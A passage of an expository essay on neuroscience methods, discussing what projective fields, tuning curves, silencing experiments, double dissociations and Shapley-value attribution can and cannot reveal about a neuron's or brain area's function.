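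These effects were small, typically changing another neuron's activity by 2.1% of its normal trial-to-trial variation. Chettih and Harvey repeated each stimulation 150 to 200 times, but estimated that they would need about 2,500 repeats for the signal from a single pair of neurons to equal the noise. They could therefore describe the average projective field of these neurons in some detail, but could not reliably map the field of any particular neuron.

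The pattern still had a detectable effect on the population as a whole. When the grating matched the target neuron's preferred orientation, the other neurons' response to that orientation fell by about 2%, and a program that guessed the orientation from their activity became about 2% less accurate. Chettih and Harvey built a simple model to explore how such suppression might be useful. They gave it gratings at 60 and 120 degrees together, which also partly excite neurons that prefer 90 degrees. In a network where similar neurons compete, the 60-degree and 120-degree neurons suppressed the ones in between, so the network recovered the two original orientations, which a network without this competition failed to separate. The model shows only that competition could serve this purpose, but it suggests that a neuron tuned to 60 degrees may be useful partly because it suppresses other neurons,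 an effect its tuning curve would not show.

The effect of one neuron is also not enough to predict what a group will do. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* describes experiments in 15 mice with more than 1,000 groups of similarly tuned neurons. The experimenters activated the neurons in each group together, without any visual stimulus. Depending on the size of the group, the surrounding network enhanced or suppressed activity that matched the group's tuning. This resembles the threshold problem in the retina. In *Theory of neuronal perturbome in cortical networks*, Sadeh and Clopath (2020) used models to examine how a neuron's influence depends on the connections around it. They argue that differences in those connections can help explain conflicting experimental results.

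Results from one part of the cortex may not hold in another either. *Local Differences in Network Organization in the Auditory and Parietal Cortex* reports differences between two other areas, based on single-neuron stimulation in ten mice.

### Can a wiring diagram replace the experiment?

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best place to check whether a wiring diagram of every synapse makes these experiments unnecessary, because biologists have had its complete diagram, or connectome, for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording calcium activity, which rises when a neuron is active, throughout the head. They used 113 worms, held still but awake, and stimulated a new neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes. The recordings included 186 of the 188 neurons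 in the head and 23,427 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs.

Only 1,314 pairs, about 6%, passed Randi and colleagues' strict test for a reliable effect. Most pairs passed neither this test nor a separate one for the absence of an effect, so pairs that failed the first test were not necessarily unconnected. Among the reliable effects, 11% were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

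Comparing these results with the connectome takes some care because a synapse count describes one direct connection, whereas stimulation reveals the combined effect of every path between two neurons. Randi and colleagues therefore used the connectome to simulate the worm's network, estimating the sign of each synapse from gene expression. They stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones.

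Neurons directly connected in the connectome were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart, and pairs with strong predicted responses tended to have stronger measured ones. But the simulation predicted the size of each pair's response very poorly. Its R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was below zero, so assigning the average response to every pair would have been more accurate.

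The simulation may be partly responsible for the mismatch, since some of its estimates of synaptic strength and sign may be wrong. The neuron AFD, for instance, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY but actually excites it. Randi and colleagues adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements as well as possible, without adding connections. The fit improved but remained poor. Their fitting procedure assumed a linear network in a steady state, so a better simulation might match the measurements somewhat better.

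Another part of the gap comes from signals that travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would barely respond to it, but all three responded strongly. They have receptors for RID's neuropeptides, and their responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally. Across the head, 53 of the 1,314 reliable effects disappeared in the mutants by an equally strict test. That is a lower limit, because a pair that communicates through both wiring and neuropeptides would not count.

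Measurements of the mutants also agreed somewhat better with the connectome, as expected if neuropeptides caused part of the discrepancy. As Randi and colleagues say, diffusion may matter less in a larger brain, where the distances are greater, but the uncertainty about strengths and signs applies to mammals too.

Randi and colleagues also tested whether the measured effects or the connectome better predicted the activity of the worm's neurons without stimulation. They recorded spontaneous activity in other worms and looked at which neurons tended to be active together. Simulations built from the measured effects predicted these correlations better than the connectome did, especially when only six neurons drove the activity. This is some evidence that the measured effects are relevant to the network's ordinary operation and are not just a product of artificial stimulation.

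### From motor cortex to muscle

Researchers who study movement had been measuring something very like a projective field since the 1970s. Some cells in the motor cortex, called corticomotoneuronal (CM) cells, appear to connect directly to the spinal neurons that drive muscles. The muscles that a CM cell excites make up its muscle field. These targets are unusually easy to interpret because experimenters know what a wrist muscle does.

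Cheney and Fetz (1985), in *Comparable Patterns of Muscle Facilitation Evoked by Individual Corticomotoneuronal (CM) Cells*, explain how to find a muscle field without stimulating anything. A monkey moves its wrist back and forth while one electrode records a cell in the motor cortex and others record electrical activity in the forearm muscles. Each time the cell fires, a computer saves the muscle activity from 5 milliseconds before the impulse to 25 milliseconds after it. The effect of a single impulse is too small to see, but averaging thousands of these segments cancels the unrelated activity. If the cell excites the muscle, the average shows a small rise that begins, on average, 6.7 milliseconds after the impulse. In one finger muscle, averaging over 10,000 impulses showed a rise of 3.1%.

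Since this method relies on correlation, another cell that fires at the same moment might cause the bump. Fetz and Cheney (1987), in *Functional relations between primate motor cortex cells and muscles*, consider this unlikely for the clear effects. Cells in the motor cortex do tend to fire together, but within a window too wide to produce such a sharp rise.

In one sample of 370 neurons active during wrist movements, 27% had a clear effect on at least one of the recorded muscles, and half of those affected more than one. Cheney and Fetz then passed a weak current through the recording electrode and averaged the muscle activity after each pulse. At two-thirds of 30 sites, the pulses excited the same muscles as the cell recorded there, in the same order of strength. At the others, the order differed by one muscle. The pulses had about six times the effect of the cell's own impulses, which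 suggests that the current activated a cluster of neighbouring cells with similar muscle fields. Different clusters can have quite different muscle fields. *Spatial Distribution of Cortical Output Zones Affecting Combinations of Forelimb Muscles* reports 26 different muscle fields among the CM cells of one monkey, and only five of those fields appeared along more than one electrode track.

Muscle fields are more stable than the projective fields in the retina. When monkeys turned their wrists to a new position, so that different muscles had to work together, CM cells mostly kept exciting the same muscles in the same proportions, though the size of an effect sometimes changed. One reason is probably that only a single synapse separates the cortical cell from the spinal neuron, so other cells have fewer places to intervene.

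The cells' activity did change with the task. Fetz and Cheney report that 14 of 23 CM cells were strongly active during careful wrist movements but fell quiet when the monkey squeezed a pair of bars, although the squeeze involved the same muscles. The muscles must have received their drive from elsewhere during the squeeze. A stable projective field therefore shows what effect a cell can have on its targets, but the cell's activity is needed to show when it has that effect.

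The full muscle field of one of these cells suggests why the cell fell quiet. It excited muscles that extend the wrist and inhibited muscles that flex it. This helps when the wrist moves back and forth, because the two groups take turns contracting. But a firm grip requires both groups to contract together, and an active cell would have weakened the flexors' contraction.

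## When does a neuron's tuning curve mislead about its function?

Physiologists can measure both when a corticomotoneuronal cell fires and what it does to the muscles, a check that most neurons don't allow. Eberhard Fetz relied on this check in *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* (1992). Physiologists had long searched the motor cortex for cells whose firing follows one quantity, such as force or limb position, and took a good match as evidence that the cell codes that quantity. Fetz objected that they usually picked these cells out of a larger population and ignored those with no simple relation to the task.

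He found many kinds of firing pattern among cells with known effects on muscles, and some bore little resemblance to the force the target muscles produced. The hidden units of artificial networks that learned movement tasks were just as varied. Cells with untidy tuning therefore also contribute to movement. And even when a cell's firing closely tracks force, the cells it projects to may not use it as a measure of force.

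An accurate tuning curve can still mislead about a neuron's function if the experimenter tried too few kinds of stimulus, if the neuron responds to several variables at once, or if the animal's behaviour does not depend on the information in the neuron's response.

### Stimuli that limit what an experimenter can find

No experimenter can try every image. Olshausen points out in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* that even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰. Physiologists who study the primary visual cortex, or V1, have mostly used spots, bars and gratings (regular patterns of stripes). Olshausen suspects that these choices shaped their conclusions, and asks whether "simple" and "complex" cells are real categories or partly a result of stimulating neurons with bars. He also notes that images come from surfaces reflecting light, which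 was roughly the starting point of the shape-from-shading network.

The 85% in the title comes from an estimate by Olshausen and David Field. They thought recordings miss 5–10% of V1 neurons because their impulses are too small to detect, another 5–10% because they seem unresponsive, and 50–60% because they rarely fire. Allowing for overlap, physiologists had adequately sampled perhaps 40% of V1 neurons. For those neurons, standard models explained 30–40% of the variation in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two figures gives 12–16%, which leaves about 85% unexplained.

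This estimate is rough. It counts every unsampled neuron as completely unexplained, although some may behave like their neighbours. Some of the unexplained variation may also be noise, which no model of the stimulus could predict. The estimate measures how well researchers can predict a neuron's firing, so even a perfect score would leave open what the firing does.

Olshausen's doubts draw on recordings from V1 neurons in anaesthetised cats. He and his colleagues mapped the neurons' receptive fields and used them to predict the same neurons' responses to film clips. Most correlations between the predicted and actual responses were well below 0.5, so in most cases the predictions accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the responses.

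Rust and Movshon (2005) reply in *In praise of artifice* that such failures reveal the limits of the models used, not of bars and gratings. The older models pass an image through one or two filters and convert the result into impulses. Physiologists had since found that models of V1 neurons often need more filters, and that the neurons adjust to brightness and contrast and adapt to recent stimulation. They had also found that stimuli outside the receptive field can suppress the neurons, and that the timing of the neurons' impulses is less random than the models assumed. They discovered all of this with artificial stimuli. The model in Olshausen's test was also limited, because his group left out the adjustment for the activity of neighbouring neurons, even though it was part of what he called the standard model.

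Rust and Movshon also see a problem with using natural images to discover what drives a neuron, because the features of these images are correlated. A long contour, for instance, usually comes with a change of texture across it. If a neuron fires when both are present, the experimenter can't tell which one mattered without assuming something about how the neuron works. With artificial stimuli, the experimenter can vary one and hold the other fixed. Rust and Movshon would therefore build models with artificial stimuli and test them with natural ones, except in higher areas of the cortex, where so little is known that natural images may be the only way to begin.

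They state that nobody has shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the fuller model fails to capture. This claim is hard to assess because, as they acknowledge, nobody could yet fit that model to an individual cell. The model had survived partly because it was untestable. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argue the opposite case, that understanding a neuron requires knowing how it responds to natural stimuli. Both sides accept that a good model must eventually predict responses to natural scenes.

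A much larger survey later supported some of Olshausen's suspicions, at least in mice. Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* reports that fewer than 10% of 60,000 neurons in the Allen Brain Observatory, a public collection of recordings, behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably but in more specialised ways, and the rest did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. A flat tuning curve for one of these unresponsive neurons would be correct, but would be a poor reason to conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with vision.

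The stimuli researchers choose also depend on which functions they have thought of. A researcher testing the shading network with bars would have had no reason to ask whether a sign unit dealt with convexity.

### Neurons that respond to several variables at once

Some neurons respond to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity. It is common in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain important for planning and following rules. In MIT's *Complex brain function depends on flexibility*, the neuroscientist Earl Miller recalls noticing many neurons there that did not fit the traditional idea of "one message per neuron".

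A small example shows what happens to a tuning curve. Suppose that a monkey sees either object A or object B while doing either a recall task or a recognition task. Let t be 1 for recall and 0 for recognition, and let o be 1 for object A and 0 for object B. A neuron with activity

h = max(0, t + o − 1)

responds as follows:

| | Object A | Object B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall task | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
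| Recognition task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | |

Suppose a neuron responds only when object A appears during a recall task. An experimenter who varies the object during recall will conclude that the neuron detects object A. One who varies the object during a recognition task will find no tuning, and one who always shows object A and varies the task will call it a recall neuron. All three measurements are correct, but none reveals that the neuron requires both object A and recall. Averaging over the other variable doesn't reveal this either, because the averages show only a preference for object A and an equal preference for recall.

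Such a neuron can be valuable because of what it makes possible downstream. Suppose the monkey must press a lever for object A in the recognition task and for object B in the recall task, but not otherwise. A cell that computes

y = t + o − 2h

gives 1 in those two cases and 0 in the other two. No weighted sum of t and o alone can do this. Whatever the weights, the sums for the two "press" cases add up to the same total as the sums for the two "don't press" cases, so the first pair cannot both lie above a threshold while the second pair lies below it. The mixed neuron solves the problem by cancelling the response when both conditions hold. Its outgoing weight of −2 is what makes it useful here, and a different downstream cell might use the same neuron with a positive weight for another purpose.

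Mattia Rigotti, Earl Miller, Stefano Fusi and colleagues looked for this property in real neurons in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013). They analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects shown in sequence, then either recognise the sequence or recall it by choosing the objects in order. Twelve sequences and two tasks gave 24 conditions. To test whether mixed responses carried information by themselves, the researchers altered the data so that no neuron's average response distinguished, for example, one task from the other. They could still decode the task from the combined activity of enough neurons. An experimenter who plotted each neuron's average response against the task in the altered data would have found only flat lines and might have concluded that the information was absent.

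They then compared the monkeys' successful and failed trials. On failed trials, the population still carried information about which objects the monkey had seen, but its activity patterns for the 24 conditions varied in fewer independent ways. The mixed responses accounted for this loss. This suggests that the monkeys needed the combinations as well as the separate facts, but the comparison shows only a correlation. Something else, such as a lapse of attention, could have caused both the loss and the errors. In a computer model by Fusi's group, a brain without mixed neurons could learn only a handful of tasks.

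If a neuron responds to a combination of variables, a label that names one variable describes only part of its response. This is consistent with Sejnowski's idea of volumes in a space of stimulus properties. An adequate description must state the combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of variables. An experiment with five variables of four values each has 1,024 conditions, and a recording session may be too short to cover them.

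### Information that behaviour does not depend on

A neuron may also carry information about a decision that the animal could make equally well without that neuron. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested this in two areas of the monkey brain in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*. Two monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point while a pattern moved for about a second, then reported its overall direction by looking at one of two targets.

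Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion in a particular direction within their receptive fields. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) respond when the monkey is about to look at a particular place. While the monkey watched the pattern, LIP neurons' firing gradually rose or fell, and it changed faster when the motion was stronger. A running total of the evidence would behave the same way, and many researchers had concluded that LIP computes such a total from MT's signals.

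LIP neurons also predicted the monkeys' choices better. Katz and colleagues measured this with choice probability, which compares a neuron's responses on trials with the same stimulus but different choices. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing doesn't help predict the choice, and 1 means that it predicts the choice perfectly. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences nearby neurons, into one area or the other, and confirmed with electrodes a millimetre away that the neurons had stopped firing. For the LIP injections, they placed one of the two targets in the affected part of the visual field.

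| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Activity during the task | Follows the motion | Resembles a running total of the evidence |
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Reduction in sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7%, not statistically significant |

Activity in LIP looked more like the decision than activity in MT did, but the monkeys apparently did not need LIP for the task. Silencing it neither reduced their sensitivity nor shifted their choices towards one target. Silencing MT impaired their performance, and the effect was specific, since performance recovered when the experimenters moved the pattern to a part of the visual field outside the silenced region.

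The drug did have an effect in LIP. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the affected side about 9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate. To check whether LIP in the other hemisphere had taken over, Katz and colleagues placed both targets on the affected side in six further sessions, but performance still did not clearly change. They suggested that LIP's decision signal might be feedback from elsewhere or a product of long training, but they did not rule out that LIP contributes alongside other areas that can support the decisions without it.

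Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues found evidence for that last possibility in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). They mapped the part of LIP with the relevant neurons in each of four monkeys, then silenced about one and a half times the volume that Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four made fewer choices towards the affected side at nearly every level of difficulty.

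In most sessions, the bias then shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the silenced neurons had not recovered. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions. The recovery seemed specific to the task, because two of the monkeys still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side at the end of the experiment. Averaging over a long session, or over many sessions, could therefore hide a real contribution from LIP.

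This probably explains only part of the disagreement. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of recovery within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues think that the smaller injections left enough working neurons nearby for the monkeys to adjust faster. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier experiment gave the monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence, though Katz and colleagues found no impairment with the usual moving dots either. Jeurissen and colleagues consistently found a bias towards one side, but the effects on sensitivity varied from monkey to monkey, so LIP in one hemisphere may influence which target a monkey chooses without being essential for judging motion.

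The original claim that LIP's signal is unnecessary for the decision is therefore too simple, but so is the inference that LIP must compute the decision because its activity resembles one. Knowing where the signal goes would help. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, was silenced, LIP neurons reached a higher firing rate before the monkey committed to a choice, on average 26.4 impulses per second instead of 20.6. The paper concludes that the threshold for ending a decision lies downstream of LIP. This fits the idea that the colliculus uses LIP's signal, although the colliculus might instead rely on another area with a similar signal.

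The weaker choice signals in MT and other visual areas may also have more than one source. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* compares these signals before and after silencing neurons in MT or V4, using slow voltage changes that reflect the activity of many cells. It attributes different frequencies to different sources, only some of which contribute to the choice. So even in MT, where silencing seriously impairs performance, a neuron's correlation with the monkey's choice does not directly measure how much the neuron contributed to it.

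### When tuning is a good guide

These cases don't mean that tuning is usually uninformative. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that a few biological constraints can make the tuning of single neurons diagnostic of the algorithm a brain uses. In an unconstrained network, a designer can often mix the signals of several neurons without changing the computation, which makes the tuning of any one neuron arbitrary. But real neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy, so some ways of distributing the same signals across neurons use less energy than others.

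Suppose that two neurons must represent two independent variables, a and b, each of which varies evenly between −1 and 1. They could represent one variable each, or each could respond to a blend of both:

separate: r₁ = a + 1,  r₂ = b + 1

blended: r₁ = (a + b)/√2 + √2,  r₂ = (a − b)/√2 + √2

Both codes carry the same information, and their responses vary by the same amount. The added constants are the smallest that keep firing rates from going below zero. Since a and b average zero, the average total rate is 2 for the separate code and 2√2, or about 2.8, for the blended code. A brain that keeps the number of impulses low would favour the separate code, and a physiologist would find one neuron tuned to a and another to b.

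The result depends on which combinations of a and b occur. If a and b are never both extreme, so that their absolute values add up to at most 1, the blended code needs constants of only 1/√2 and its total falls to about 1.4, which is lower than the separate code's total. Whittington and Dorrell therefore expect separate tuning only when the inputs cover enough of the square of possible combinations.

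In their second example, the tuning of the hidden neurons reveals which of two solutions a network uses. The network must classify four points that form the exclusive-or (XOR) problem in two dimensions, x and y, but a third dimension, z, also separates the classes. When the separation along z is large, the network uses z directly and needs only two hidden neurons. When it is small, the network ignores z and develops four hidden neurons, one for each point. Whittington and Dorrell show that the energy each solution requires can determine which one the network uses.

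The four neurons in the second solution have mixed selectivity, since each responds to a combination of x and y. This argument is therefore consistent with Rigotti's results. Neurons may keep variables separate where combining them has no benefit and mix them where the task requires it. A physiologist can tell which is the case by testing combinations of the variables.

Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Their best evidence comes from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, where researchers have fairly precise theories of the task. They concede that vision needs much more work, since the algorithm and often the task are unknown. An energy budget also would not solve the problem in the earlier toy network of edge and slant outputs. It would favour merging the two identically tuned units, which halves total activity but leaves one unit with two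 functions.

Another defence is that tuning is often easy to describe once researchers try enough stimuli. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons in macaques. For each neuron, they used a "digital twin", an artificial network fitted to the neuron's responses to natural images, to search 1.2 million photographs for the 15 that should excite it most. If the neuron had enough baseline activity, they also searched for the 15 that should suppress it most. A language model captioned these images and condensed the captions into a short description of the neuron's preferences. One V4 neuron's description was of a prominent, high-contrast, eye-like shape.

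Lad and colleagues then had an image generator draw new pictures from each description, adjusted their position, size and angle, and measured how strongly the digital twin responded. In both areas, the best picture raised the response above the 95th percentile for natural images in 96.1% of neurons. Random photographs with the same adjustments did this in only 8–9%. Pictures drawn from descriptions of what suppresses a neuron lowered the response below the 5th percentile in 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56.6% of V1 neurons, compared with 23.5% for random photographs in V1.

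These results weaken the suspicion that most visual neurons are too complicated to describe. Searching a huge range of photographs also reduces the bias that comes from choosing bars in advance. However, the tests used the digital twins rather than the living neurons, so any errors in the twins carry over to the results. The standard is also fairly modest, because one successful picture per neuron is enough and a description doesn't have to predict responses in the middle of the range.

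The procedure mostly recovered what physiologists already knew about V1, describing its neurons in terms of oriented edges, pattern fineness and contrast. Lad and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence that the method works. But a sign unit from the shading network would probably get a similar description and pass the same test, even though its function concerns convexity.

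## What can be inferred from damaging or silencing neurons?

Damaging or silencing part of a brain tests whether behaviour depends on that part, which a tuning curve cannot do. Lehky and Sejnowski ran this kind of test when they removed hidden units from the shading network, as did the physiologists who silenced MT and LIP. The reasoning from such an experiment often has three steps:

1. Removing X impairs Y.
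2. Therefore the animal needs X for Y.
3. Therefore X computes Y.

The third step does not follow from the second. Unplugging a computer stops it from adding numbers, but the power cable doesn't do arithmetic. Even the second step needs qualification, since the experiment shows only that an animal did worse at a particular time after a particular kind of damage.

In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, the psychologist Richard Gregory uses a radio to illustrate the problem. Removing a part, such as a resistor, may make the radio howl, but this doesn't mean the part was there to suppress howling. Gregory thought neurologists often made this mistake when a patient developed a new symptom after brain damage. A radio without one of its parts is a different system, in which each remaining part works under new conditions.

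An amplifier can howl when some of its output leaks back into its input. Suppose each trip around this loop multiplies the signal by 0.8, so that only about a tenth of it remains after ten trips. If removing the resistor raises the factor to 1.1, the signal grows to 2.6 times its original size in ten trips and keeps growing until the amplifier reaches its limit. The howl depends on the whole loop, and the resistor's usual function may be quite different, such as setting the voltage at which another component works.

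Gregory accepted that vision, memory and planning have rough locations in the brain, but he objected to deducing what each part does from the symptoms that follow its removal. He thought recordings and brain scans raise the same difficulty.

### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists have a stronger form of the argument, which compares two kinds of damage and two abilities. Suppose one patient has trouble reading but recognises faces normally. This single dissociation is weak evidence for a reading centre, because reading may be the harder task and suffer first from any damage. If a second patient, with damage elsewhere, reads normally but has trouble recognising faces, the two cases form a double dissociation. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both cases. The traditional conclusion is that the brain has separate modules for reading and recognising faces.

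*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged this conclusion with an artificial network. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, the network learned to produce the meanings of words from their spellings. It had feed-forward connections, which carry signals from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections, which form loops and can help complete a partly correct pattern. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. By the usual reasoning, these results would imply a separate module for each kind of word, but every word used both sets of connections.

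However, the network's two sets of connections did have different roles, and the double dissociation correctly reflected this. It would be a mistake to name those roles after the words most affected by damage. A more serious problem for the traditional inference is that random damage to either set of connections could produce either deficit, so two patients with opposite deficits might have damage to the same pathway.

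*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism and attributes its apparent double dissociations to chance. For example, suppose researchers damage 1,000 copies of a network at random and test each copy on two tasks. The average scores are equal, but the difference between a copy's two scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 copies will then score at least 20 points lower on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will show the opposite pattern. Someone who studied only the most extreme case of each kind would see a clear double dissociation. This is a risk in neuropsychology, where patients with unusually selective deficits attract the most attention.

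The explanation is less convincing when the same damage reliably produces the same deficit in many patients or animals. Random differences may also average out in larger networks. *Double Dissociation in Artifical Neural Networks* examines small networks trained on two tasks and raises the question of how its results would scale up.

Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) defended the use of evidence from brain damage. They used network models of spelling with blurred internal boundaries, and argued that the effects of damage can still help researchers choose between such models. The psychologist Nick Chater took a position between the two sides. Some deficits are hard for certain models to explain, such as being unable to read invented words while still reading most familiar words. But he concluded that there is no general rule for inferring the structure of the mind from a double dissociation,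 so researchers must judge each case using other evidence as well. This seems right, since a double dissociation rules out some explanations but leaves several others.

### A skill that survived permanent damage but not brief silencing

Many neuroscientists prefer temporary silencing to permanent lesions because it gives an animal little time to compensate. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that such sudden silencing can also disrupt circuits other than the one being silenced.

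Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. In an earlier study, the same laboratory had found that trained rats could still perform the task after losing the relevant part of the motor cortex. Otchy and colleagues instead injected muscimol, the drug from the LIP experiments, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. The drug probably reached much less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed, but the rats' movements became disordered and their success rate fell sharply.

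One rat that underwent both procedures performed badly under the lowest dose of muscimol, but ten days after a permanent lesion it performed as well as before, without having practised in between. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the comparison began when Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, accidentally damaged part of a rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy that part completely.

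Activating neurons had a similar effect to silencing them. In five other rats, Otchy and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the motor cortex just after the first press. A 50-millisecond flash was enough to disrupt the movement, even though the same light caused no visible movement when the rats were at rest.

To find the cause, Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuit is better understood. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with permanent lesions of Nif on both sides of the brain began singing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. Five others received muscimol in Nif. They usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had lost their structure and resembled those of birds without a working HVC. Injecting the same dose 0.3 to 0.5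 mm above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so it is unlikely that the drug had just leaked into HVC.

The birds with lesions had not sung during the first day, so the same problem might have gone unheard. Otchy and colleagues therefore destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC on that side. The lesion was nearly complete in four of 11 birds. HVC's background activity dropped at once and then recovered over several hours. When these birds resumed singing, after a little over an hour on average, some of their songs were badly degraded. Their songs were reliably normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song had returned to its earlier pattern by the third day.

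A model of HVC offers a possible explanation for this recovery. In the model, 80 groups of neurons form a chain in which each group excites the next. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a neuron needs an input of 10 to fire and receives 7 from the previous group and 4 from Nif. The total of 11 is enough, but without Nif the neuron receives only 7, and the chain may stop there. Neurons can adjust their sensitivity, however, to keep their activity near its usual level. If the input needed to fire gradually falls to 6.5, the chain works again without Nif.

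In this example, Nif's input helps each neuron reach its threshold, but the order of the song depends on the connections within the chain. The full model predicted that after Nif's removal, songs would slow down and often stop early, then recover, as happened in the birds. Otchy and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same recovery.

An area is "permissive" for a behaviour if the behaviour depends on the area's activity at the time but not on any essential information from it. An "instructive" area supplies information or a computation that the animal cannot get elsewhere. Suddenly silencing either kind of area can impair behaviour. The birds with lesions on both sides recovered their own songs without practising, so the information needed to produce those songs must have survived outside Nif. Nif does help young finches learn to imitate a song, just as rats need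 their motor cortex to learn the lever task.

The evidence for the rats is less complete, because Otchy and colleagues did not identify or record from the downstream circuits involved. Still, the same concern applies to many experiments that silence neurons with light. *Differential Involvement of Three Brain Regions during Mouse Skill Learning* warns that suppressing a mouse's primary visual cortex may disturb connected areas more than losing visual input alone would.

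It also affects how to interpret an experiment published a week before Otchy's. Guo, Graves and colleagues (2015, *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement*) trained mice to reach for, grab and eat a food pellet. Suddenly inhibiting the cortex prevented the movement or froze it partway through, but untrained movements of the same limb continued normally. When the inhibition ended, trained, hungry mice made the whole movement even with no pellet or cue. Guo and colleagues concluded that cortical activity is necessary and sufficient for the skill.

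We cannot tell from the freezing alone whether the cortex is instructive or permissive. The movement after the inhibition is better evidence that the cortex has a specific role in the skill, since it occurred only in trained, hungry animals. But a signal can start a movement without containing the instructions for it. The two tasks also differ, and one may depend on the cortex more than the other.

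A deficit can fade because the animal learns to compensate, so recovery alone does not show that the silenced area was merely permissive. Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys could have learned to compensate after LIP was silenced, because they kept performing the task as their deficits faded, whereas Otchy's animals could recover without practice.

### When single lesions show nothing

Lesions can also make an important part look useless if another part can do the same job. *Methods matter* gives an example from eye movement control. The frontal eye field, in the cortex, and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Permanently losing either one causes an animal only temporary difficulty with rapid eye movements, but losing both causes lasting difficulty.

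A network with two units, A and B, shows the problem in its simplest form. Its performance is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails. In one version either unit is enough, and in the other the network needs both:

| Working units | Performance if either is enough | Performance if the network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If either of two units is enough for full performance, removing one at a time has no effect, so each appears to contribute nothing. If the network needs both, removing either one abolishes performance, so each appears to be responsible for all of it. The apparent contributions add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, while the actual performance is 1.

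Keinan et al. (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, proposed a remedy based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The idea is to assemble the network one unit at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each unit adds when it joins. The Shapley value of unit i is the average of these additions:

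γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

Here n is the number of units, R is one of the n! possible orders, Sᵢ(R) is the set of units that come before unit i in that order, and v(S) is the network's performance when only the units in S are working. The rule gives equal credit to interchangeable units and no credit to a unit that never makes a difference. If the network scores 0 with no units working, the units' values add up to the intact network's performance.

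Two units can join the network in only two orders, so each goes first once. When either unit is enough, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. When the network needs both, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1, which again gives each unit ½. Shapley values correct both errors from single lesions, but they are the same for these two networks, which work differently.

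To tell whether two units are redundant or both needed, one can take the contribution of the pair and subtract the contribution each unit makes when the other is missing. If either unit is enough, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which indicates redundancy. If the network needs both, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, which indicates that the units contribute more together than separately.

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single and multiple lesions in a network that played *Space Invaders*. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections, which an evolutionary algorithm had selected. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a typical person.

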